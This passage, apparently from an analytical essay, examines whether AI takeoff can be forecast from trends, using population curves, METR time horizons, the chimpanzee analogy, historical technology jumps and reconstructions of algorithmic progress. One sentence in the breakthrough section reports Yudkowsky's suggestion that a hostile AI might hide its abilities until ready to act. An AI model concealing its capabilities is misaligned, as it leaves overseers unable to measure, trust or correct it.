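These results support the claim that people can extend a trend without knowing the inventions behind it. Some of the 53 records contain clear changes of trend, and Farmer and Lafond count the resulting errors. But their selection of technologies makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. They dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, and a forecaster at the start of those two records could not have known that neither technology would improve.

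The study also tests a narrower claim than a singularity requires. It extrapolates costs at a constant average rate for at most two decades, and at the longest horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast. It does not show that a rising growth rate will keep rising.

### A population curve that ends in 2026

One famous forecast did extend a rising growth rate. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

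N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p is about 2, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time, and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026.

The team's explanation was that crowding makes life harder in most species, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can be better at overcoming nature. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as a loop in which more people make technology advance faster and better technology supports more people.

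Past population data seemed to confirm the formula. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, fairly close to the actual figure of about 3.0 billion, but roughly 27 billion for 2020, when the actual figure was 7.8 billion.

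The formula required the population to grow by about 14% in 2020 alone. Even if nobody died, that would take 144 births for every thousand people. If women of childbearing age were a quarter of the population, each would have to give birth about every 21 months.

The formula's failure took a long time to show. According to Alexander, population growth slowed in the 1960s, yet in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a comment in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the end date, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it fell behind from about 1993. The formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, so close to the real number that the year of crossing depends on which population estimate is used.

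The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The curve held while better technology led to more people, and it failed after families began to have fewer children and the gains from technology went into higher incomes instead. The problem was not visible in total population for about thirty years, but someone who knew the cause and watched births could have noticed it much sooner. Alexander suggests that AI might restart the loop between technology and population by turning money into researchers without waiting for more people to be born.

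### How the chosen window sets the date

Even when a trend continues, the forecast depends on which part of it one extends. On METR's time-horizon measure, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is log2(167/12) = 3.8 doublings beyond that.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several doubling times, depending on the first year included in the fit.

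| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 11 months | Early 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 16 months | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Just over 24 months | Early 2028 |

All three rows use the same measure, the same data and an exponential curve. The longest window might seem best because it contains the most models, but if the pace really changed in 2024, the older models describe a process that no longer exists. If the faster pace came from something companies can scale up only for a few years, though, the older rate may be the better guide. Choosing between these windows requires a view about what caused the faster pace, which the trend alone doesn't provide.

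The second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra, about one working week in September 2026, does not show which rate is right. Starting from 12 hours in February, the fast rate would give about 60 hours by September and the slow rate about 25, and a working week lies between them.

The starting point is also uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the fast rate, month-long tasks would arrive 15 months after February 2026 if the true figure is 5 hours, and four months after if it is 66. At the slow rate, the range is about nine to 33 months.

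METR has also revised its estimates. When it introduced the larger task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 previously measured models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. In March a change to its modelling assumptions lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For example, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours in January, but is about 4.9 hours in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which uses METR's data file as it stood on 6 October.

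Cutting the starting value by 20% delays the forecast date by only a third of a doubling time, which is one month at the fast rate and two at the slow one. But a correction that mainly affects recent models also makes the fitted trend less steep, and an error in the slope would grow with the length of the forecast.

### Metrics, limits and unexplained curves

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted to find. Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether anyone believed that a calculating device from 1901 could match the price-performance of one from 2001.

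This is a good answer for computing. Farmer and Lafond cite other long-run studies that also find faster-than-exponential improvement. But it only addresses the objection about the choice of points. The choice of metric is a harder problem, especially in AI.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what AI systems can do without a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning they usually write out before answering. On 43 benchmarks, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answer about half of the questions that take people around three minutes. The length of question they can answer at this success rate has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. At that rate, models are almost twelve years away from doing month-long tasks without a chain of thought.

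Someone who trusts trends can reply that both measures have grown exponentially, so the exponential pattern does not depend on the metric, although the date does. METR's measure is also more relevant to practical work, because people normally let AI systems reason. These points fairly answer the charge that the curves are artefacts, but they give no reason to trust a date from either curve.

The older objection is that exponential growth eventually meets limits. Rabbits in Australia multiplied exponentially until food and space ran short, and critics expect technological growth to slow in the same way. Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology reaches its limits, but he argues that the process as a whole draws on two resources that do not run out: its own growing stock of tools, and the variety of ideas and markets. He estimates that the physical limits of computation are more than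 a century away. David Roodman, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, but adds that nobody can be sure the next slowdown will end that way.

Another version of this objection concerns economic models rather than physical resources. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that forecasts of runaway growth follow trivially from one assumption, that returns to accumulated capital do not diminish. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows.

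The best reply is that a limit matters only if it comes before the level the forecast is about. The time horizon can double 3.8 more times even if growth later stops. This defends forecasts of crossing a level, such as the one for month-long tasks, much better than it defends forecasts of a rising growth rate. World population, for example, departed from von Foerster's curve when it was under six billion, long before people ran out of room.

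The last objection is that nobody should trust a trend without knowing what produces it. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replies that this objection applies equally to forecasts of constant growth. Economists disagree about why growth sped up over history and why it has been roughly constant since 1900. A forecaster who trusts none of their explanations still knows that growth has sped up greatly before, and should therefore give some probability to it happening again.

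Farmer and Lafond's results strengthen that answer for short forecasts of trends with a steady rate, where extrapolating without an explanation has worked reasonably well. For an accelerating curve, the population record is a reason to give no more than a modest probability to the curve continuing. The population formula had fitted for nearly two thousand years, and a forecaster could see why it would stop fitting only by looking at the birth rate, which the formula does not include.

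## The argument that takeoff needs a breakthrough

World population fell below von Foerster's curve because of a change in family size that his formula left out. On the breakthrough account, AI trends also leave out what matters most, a discovery that nobody has made yet, but this time the curve would break upwards. The argument has four premises:

1. Present AI methods lack something that a takeoff requires.
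2. What they lack is one idea or a few, not thousands of small improvements.
3. Once someone has the idea, developers can exploit it quickly, because the hardware already exists.
4. Trends from before the discovery are therefore a poor guide to what happens after it.

Someone who accepts only part of this argument might think that an idea is missing but that developers would need decades to exploit it. They would expect a long wait and then a gradual takeoff.

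### What language models may lack

Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models, neural networks that learn mostly by predicting human-written text. Some prominent researchers think this is the wrong starting point. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning but will not be a language model. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted LeCun as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

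Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out a detailed version of the breakthrough account in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that language models will never carry out large projects without human help, however much developers add to them. His example is writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. Groups of people have done this, so some algorithm can do it.

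Continual learning is one of several candidates for the missing ability. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed once training ends, so it keeps nothing from one task to the next unless other software stores notes for it. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to keep learning, so it might fail a test today and solve the same problem later without help from its developers.

LeCun's preferred candidate is a world model, which lets a system plan by predicting how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Another candidate is the ability to learn from little data. Byrnes points out that a person operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control improves rapidly within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. These may be separate problems, or they may all come from one gap in how language models learn, in which case fewer new ideas may be needed.

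Test results from 2026 make it harder to argue that current methods are missing anything. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, it reported a best score of 0.5% for leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September on the standard set-up, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons.

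On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a different set-up that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. At least on this test, ordinary engineering seems able to make up for some of what the model lacks.

A sceptic can rightly reply that a game is short and has a definite goal, whereas founding a company takes years and nobody supplies the goal. But if sceptics move to a harder test after every success, no result can refute their claim. Byrnes avoids this by naming his test in advance, but the test is very demanding, and AI systems could transform research long before they passed it.

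The scores also don't show that existing ideas were enough. AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, so one of the missing ideas may already have contributed to the gain. The results are strong evidence against the narrow claim that language models cannot cope with unfamiliar situations, but weaker evidence against the claim that they cannot run a project for years. Byrnes doesn't argue for his view of language models in the essay. He says only that people will find out quite soon, and that he could be wrong.

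### The brain as evidence for a simple idea

If something is missing, Byrnes thinks it is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out blank. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells.

The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which Byrnes considers small. Yet that one design, without modification, was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories disagree and have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes concludes that an extremely powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has worked it out.

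The cortex shows that such an algorithm exists, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. If only a thousandth of that described how the brain learns, the description would still be as long as a 400-page book, with room for thousands of separate ideas. Even a method that is easy to describe can take years to find and refine, as language models did.

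Another argument against a single all-important idea comes from evolution. Natural selection keeps changes that are immediately useful, so the brain's design probably came from many steps that each helped a little. But AI researchers who copy the brain piece by piece need not follow the same order, and they might see little benefit until they are nearly finished. Similarly, someone who copies a clock one gear at a time has nothing that tells the time until the last gear is in place, even if clockmakers reached the design through a series of cruder clocks.

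### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky has used a related argument since his 2008 debate with Hanson. Animals' brains improved for hundreds of millions of years with modest results, such as better memory or a few more instincts. Then, after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, humans developed language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. In Astral Codex Ten's version of the argument, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to a species that took over the world.

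Evolution took about seven million years to get from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence. If evolutionary history began 500 million years ago, that is 1.4% of the total. The same share of AI's history, counted from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, is about one year. Astral Codex Ten, which makes this comparison, calls it very forced, but it gives an idea of how short the period between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI could be.

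In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argues that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture, not brain design. He also sees little reason to think that people with a high IQ have some feature of brain architecture that others lack. Their abilities at different tasks could be correlated for other reasons, such as brain chemistry or the fact that skill at one task helps with another.

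If Hanson is right, the comparison gives us less reason to look for one missing algorithm, because a single human brain without culture would not achieve much either. But takeoff could still be fast, because an AI with a new learning algorithm could read what people have already written instead of waiting thousands of years for a culture to build up.

Christiano replies that chimpanzees did not survive by doing science or building technology, so evolution selected little for these abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them could remain unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales shoot up overnight when it finally does. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such easy improvements early and leave no large one for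 later.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain was general enough for nuclear physics. Chimpanzees are nearly useless for such work because it requires many different skills at once. He conceded that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for it directly. But he saw no reason to assume that developers would first get a system with most of the depth and range of human intelligence and only a tenth of its practical effect.

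I. J. Good's argument left open how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky used human evolution to address that question too, in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. According to the summary in *New report*, the growth of hominid brains is evidence that the benefit of extra brain tissue was rising, presumably because the wiring had improved. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging brains once the added energy demand outweighed the added benefit. If this is correct, better algorithms and bigger brains each made the other more valuable. That supports steep returns, but millions of years of growth look more like a long chain of improvements than one decisive idea.

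Christiano admits that the chimpanzee example is awkward for his view, and he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the example deserves little weight. It mainly shows that a modest change in design can bring a large practical gain when nobody has been working towards that gain. That condition is much harder to meet for AI than it was for chimpanzees, because billions of dollars now go into making AI more capable.

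### Whether innovation comes in large lumps

Hanson's broader objection is that important progress rarely depends on one idea. He writes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) that one small AI system is unlikely to improve suddenly and take over the world, because innovation is rarely lumpy enough for that. Innovation is lumpy when a few large advances make up most of the progress. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records two pieces of evidence. Measured by citations per paper, academic progress is not lumpy in any field, and studies of innovation find that most of it consists of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones.

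Citations are an imperfect measure because the number of later papers that cite a work may be only loosely related to how much it improved a machine's abilities. The evidence on innovation in general is more relevant, but it doesn't rule out an occasional big idea either.

Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. He offers some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat that appeared in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. All but perhaps the last could have come years earlier, but few people were looking for them. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that has long carried a million-dollar prize. A large reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a proof soon, and the proof might still turn out to be short.

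Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Yudkowsky considered AlphaZero strong evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one large advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how lumpy AI progress is, just as one big earthquake should barely change an estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur. He added that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

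Whether Hanson is right depends on how many ordinary advances accompany the very large ones. Suppose one theory implies that 5% of important AI advances are very large, and a rival theory implies 20%. One very large advance multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 4, and two in a row multiply them by 16. But if one very large advance comes with ten ordinary ones, the odds are multiplied by 4 × (0.80/0.95)^10, or about 0.7, which slightly favours the first theory. The famous successes support Yudkowsky's view only if one leaves out the ordinary results.

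### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts (2019) tried to count large jumps across the history of technology. The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases. They looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, partly by asking for suggestions, and then chose metrics that might show it. They studied 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, ship sizes and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

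AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends, and one of a hundred years or more in 15. Some of these jumps were doubtful because the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to establish a clear trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump of at least a hundred years that the researchers considered a clear break. Ten events were behind these clear breaks. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace wrote that closer checking might well change that list of events by one or two, but that she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

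AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general jump, because the researchers picked trends where they suspected a jump. The true rate depends on how many trends without jumps they passed over. If they chose the 38 most promising of 380 similar trends, and none of the others had a clear jump of that size, the rate would be 3%. A smaller bias makes the figure too low. The researchers studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

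Even in this favourable selection, large clear jumps accounted for only 14% of all progress on average. They occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. This supports Hanson's claim that most progress comes from smaller advances.

The type of metric also made a difference. The following table counts all jumps, including the doubtful ones.

| What the metric measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
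|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Most jumps occurred in features that nobody was trying to maximise for their own sake. A shipowner, for example, wants to carry cargo or passengers at a profit, and a bigger ship is only sometimes the best way to do that. Measures closer to the purpose of the product had few jumps, and none as large as a hundred years of progress. This fits Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzee case, in which ability can leap if nobody has been optimising for it. But that row of the table has only six trends, so the pattern could easily be chance.

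Whether nuclear weapons, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, count as a sudden jump depends on the metric. They increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak. A gradualist could cite the cost figures, but the harm to the people of Hiroshima came from the energy of one bomb, whatever it cost.

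Like chess, image recognition had no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, even when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, won a major competition in 2012. However, AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

The survey measures jumps in years of earlier progress. This is a bigger limitation for AI than for ships or bridges, because AI has been improving so quickly that even a much smaller jump would be dramatic. Suppose a new idea produced ten years' worth of progress in one year. AI Impacts would subtract the year that passed and record a jump of nine years, below its lowest threshold. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the ECI, those ten years of progress would be a gain of 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore only weak evidence that AI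 won't have a breakthrough big enough to start a takeoff.

### How quickly developers could exploit a discovery

Byrnes thinks the hardware for human-level AI is already plentiful. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could run such an AI at human speed and train it from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. He also expects the remaining research to go quickly, with zero to thirty person-years of work between the first impressive results of the new method and superintelligence. He says the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes continued progress with language models, implies millions of person-years for the same gap.

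Imitation is the main reason for this difference. Language models become useful early because they copy what people have written, but Byrnes thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games, and would look unimpressive for most of that time. But a method that can reach human understanding without copying it should be able to go beyond it with little extra work.

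Byrnes relates this to a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The rate of progress is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the AI, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the AI is to improve. In the feedback account, progress speeds up because AI systems add so much effort that optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance. In Byrnes's version, a new method makes recalcitrance low. If recalcitrance fell to a tenth, progress would be ten times faster with the same researchers working at the same speed.

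Byrnes disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who puts great weight on AI improving AI. Byrnes agrees that this would happen but thinks it would only shorten an already short period. In his view, by the time an AI was excellent at AI research, it would also be excellent at nearly everything else, so the decisive change would already be over. He expects AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most about two years, and possibly in no time at all if a single training run covers the whole change.

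That is possible only if training is fast. Byrnes expects a run from a blank start to adult human level to take a couple of weeks, because developers will have made the method efficient while it was still obscure. Two years would then leave time for about fifty runs in a row, each using what researchers learned from the one before. If a run took three months, there would be time for only eight. Researchers can run several variants at once, but they have to wait for the results before using them in the next run, so the plausibility of the two-year limit depends partly on how long a run takes.

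The bigger objection is that the first working version would probably be inefficient. Suppose it needed 100,000 chips to do what a later version could do on one, and researchers halved the requirement every six months. Getting from the data centre to the gaming computer would take more than eight years. Large companies would have useful versions of the new AI for most of that time, and the world would notice. They might also combine it with language models, which could make an early version useful while it still learned poorly by itself.

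Byrnes answers that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name what would hold progress back. He cannot think of anything that would let a new method do impressive things yet stop it from reaching superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. Slow gains in efficiency could be such an obstacle, but he expects efficiency to improve quickly too, because neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and researchers could draw on them as soon as they understood the main idea.

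The example of AlphaZero doesn't settle the matter either. Older chess programs took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion in 1997, and AlphaZero appeared two decades after that. If AI in general followed this pattern, language models would already do much of the world's intellectual work before a new method overtook them. The new method might still improve very quickly, but Byrnes expects it to arrive in a world much like today's, and under this pattern it would not.

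Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to expect developers to exploit a new method quickly that assumes much less than the gaming chip argument does. Developers took five years to get from the transformer, the network design behind language models, in 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022, and they spent most of that time scaling up. Today the large data centres already exist, so a company willing to bet on a new method could give it enough compute to train a brain-sized model right away. That would remove only one of the delays, since developers would still have to find out which data, training tasks and software suit the new method.

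AI Impacts considers a similar argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, that when researchers find the right AI design, they should already have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. Searching for a good design probably takes more compute than training one, and training takes more than running the finished system. AI Impacts replies that the copies would replace software that was only slightly worse, as a new audio player replaces the old one on millions of computers. Copying a system can make an existing jump in capability more important but cannot create one. So plentiful hardware makes a takeoff sudden only if the new idea is already a large improvement, which depends on the earlier premises.

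### What a breakthrough would do to the trend

Progress can stay on trend even if it requires a breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten argues that new AI methods have so far allowed scaling to continue after old ones stopped producing better results with more compute. While language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk money on an alternative. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume from about the same point at about the same rate. Moore's law similarly continued through several changes of technology.

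AI Impacts' survey includes cases in which progress sped up after a breakthrough. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. In both cases, forecasters who extended the earlier trend would have been wrong for decades.

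Yudkowsky has two further reasons to distrust trends, at least those in economic output. The first is that governments can keep imperfect AI off the market for years, so systems that already work may barely affect output. He has said, apparently in earnest, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. The second is that a capable AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities until it was ready to act. In either case, AI could improve smoothly while its visible effects stayed flat and then changed abruptly. Both points are much weaker against trends in test scores, although an AI that hid its abilities could distort those as well.

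If trends cannot date the breakthrough, something else has to. Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for events with no known schedule. If the last event of a certain kind happened T years ago, the chance of waiting more than x further years for the next one is

T / (T + x)

If the last major idea came T years ago, the chance of going another x years without an equally important one is three quarters when x is a third of T, and a half when x equals T. Language models began with the transformer nine years ago, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2010, the chance reaches those same levels after about five, 16 and 48 years.

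These numbers are rough, since each depends on a single date and on someone's judgment of which ideas were equally important. If the missing idea is only as big as the step to reasoning models in 2024, the 25% point is eight months away. Still, the calculation is a good answer to people who conclude that takeoff must be far off because AI needs a new idea. The breakthrough account makes the date more uncertain, which raises the chance of an early takeoff as well as a late one. Byrnes himself guesses five to 25 years.

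Whether the new method would start on the old trend line or far above it depends mostly on how efficiently it used compute. Byrnes points out that older neural networks and transformers already follow different curves of performance against compute, and he expects the next method to differ much more. If it needed as much compute as language models for the same ability, it would begin roughly where they stopped, as Astral Codex Ten predicts. If it needed a thousandth as much, running it in existing data centres would have the same effect as multiplying their compute by a thousand. Developers who increase compute fourfold each year would otherwise need five years to get that much growth. Byrnes calls his figure a guess, based on opinions about what the brain computes.

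## How much single inventions have moved AI progress

Byrnes expects the next AI method to differ from language models even more than transformers differ from older networks. Researchers have closely studied two past inventions that give some idea of how such a change affects the trend in AI progress. The transformer appeared in 2017 and replaced the networks that developers had used for text. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, around when several measures of AI progress began to rise faster.

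### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months. They based the estimate on the published results of hundreds of models, which do not show which methods produced the gain. The estimate therefore cannot confirm that the gain came from a steady stream of small improvements, as the trend account describes, although it looks that way.

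*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on where this progress came from. It expresses each method's contribution as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed for the same performance.

They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, trained the altered network, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. (Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better.)

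| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals at a stable size | From after each layer to before it | 1.87x |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | From SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Position encoding, which tracks word order | From sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Activation function, which transforms each neuron's signal | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | Several common ones | Under 1.05x |

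Each of these changes gave a gain of less than 2x, and the gains overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues put older versions of four components into the same network, multiplying the separate gains predicted a difference of 3.55x, but they measured 1.33x. They compare putting old components into a modern network to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it, and the test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

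The whole change from a pre-2017 network to the modern transformer gave a 7.9x gain at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for changes they had not tested: about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the network processes each word), 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting up text. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

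### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor when they varied the size of the networks. They compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for text before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a compressed memory of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look directly at every earlier word.

The LSTMs trained had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and the transformers had 1.6 to 29 million. In both families, the loss fell towards a floor of about 1.9, which reflects the inherent unpredictability of text. The part of the loss above that floor was proportional to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer, where C is training compute.

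This small difference in exponents makes a large difference in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. If both curves continue to the compute levels of 2017, the factor rises to about 77. A method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute is called a scale-dependent innovation.

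By contrast, the later changes to the transformer hardly affected the exponent. It was 0.089 with the four older components and 0.093 in the modern version, and changing the optimiser made little difference either.

Gundlach and colleagues found another change whose benefit grows with scale, in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that favoured bigger networks. Under that rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute would make the network 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times more data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about ten times each for the same increase in compute. The older rule works well at the scales where OpenAI tested it but wastes more and more compute at larger scales.

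Gundlach and colleagues combine these results for a model trained with the typical compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. They measure each gain's share of the total by its logarithm because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
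| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting up text, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain this gap.

### How one invention produces a smooth curve

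A single invention can look like years of steady invention if compute grows steadily. Suppose a developer trains an early-style transformer with compute C. To reach the same loss, an LSTM would need compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The transformer's gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain ∝ C^1.33 / C = C^0.33

Ten times more compute therefore roughly doubles the gain. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 60%, each year without any further invention. Gundlach and colleagues put the rate at 63%. At that rate, the 77x gain in 2017 grows to about 1,400x by 2023, close to the product of the first two gains in the table.

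How fast AI methods appear to improve depends on the baseline they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. Someone who compared each year's best methods with those of 2012 would see progress as a smooth exponential, but that wouldn't show that researchers were finding new methods at a constant rate.

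The gain also depends on continued spending on compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, estimates that training became 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations, training would have become 155 times more efficient, almost entirely because of the transformer, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

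The transformer should still have caused a jump, since a 77x gain is about four years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. That is well below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Gradual adoption could also have hidden the jump, because the first transformers were small and the gain is smallest for small models. That would fit the GPT models' scores on Penn Treebank, which mostly stayed on trend.

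### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The experiments were tiny, with final runs that took three days on eight graphics chips, the largest using roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. Extending the curves to 2023 means assuming that they stay straight on logarithmic axes as computation grows by a further factor of about 60,000.

Over such a distance, small errors in the slope matter a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so their share is much more certain than the total.

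The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have tried to do the same for the older design. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs and found that one-layer LSTMs did better than two-layer ones, but they acknowledge that more extensive tuning could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. Their figure for the Chinchilla rule assumes that developers had followed the 2020 rule, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they had.

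Even the 22,000x figure they set out to explain is doubtful. They cite Whitfill's argument that it could be about ten times too high, because the models with better methods also tended to have more compute. In that case, the reconstruction would explain more progress than took place. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

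Gundlach and colleagues may understate the share of scale-dependent changes because they treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2x gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from these designs grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 10^22 operations and the other 20x at 10^20. The estimates differ, but both are well above 2x.

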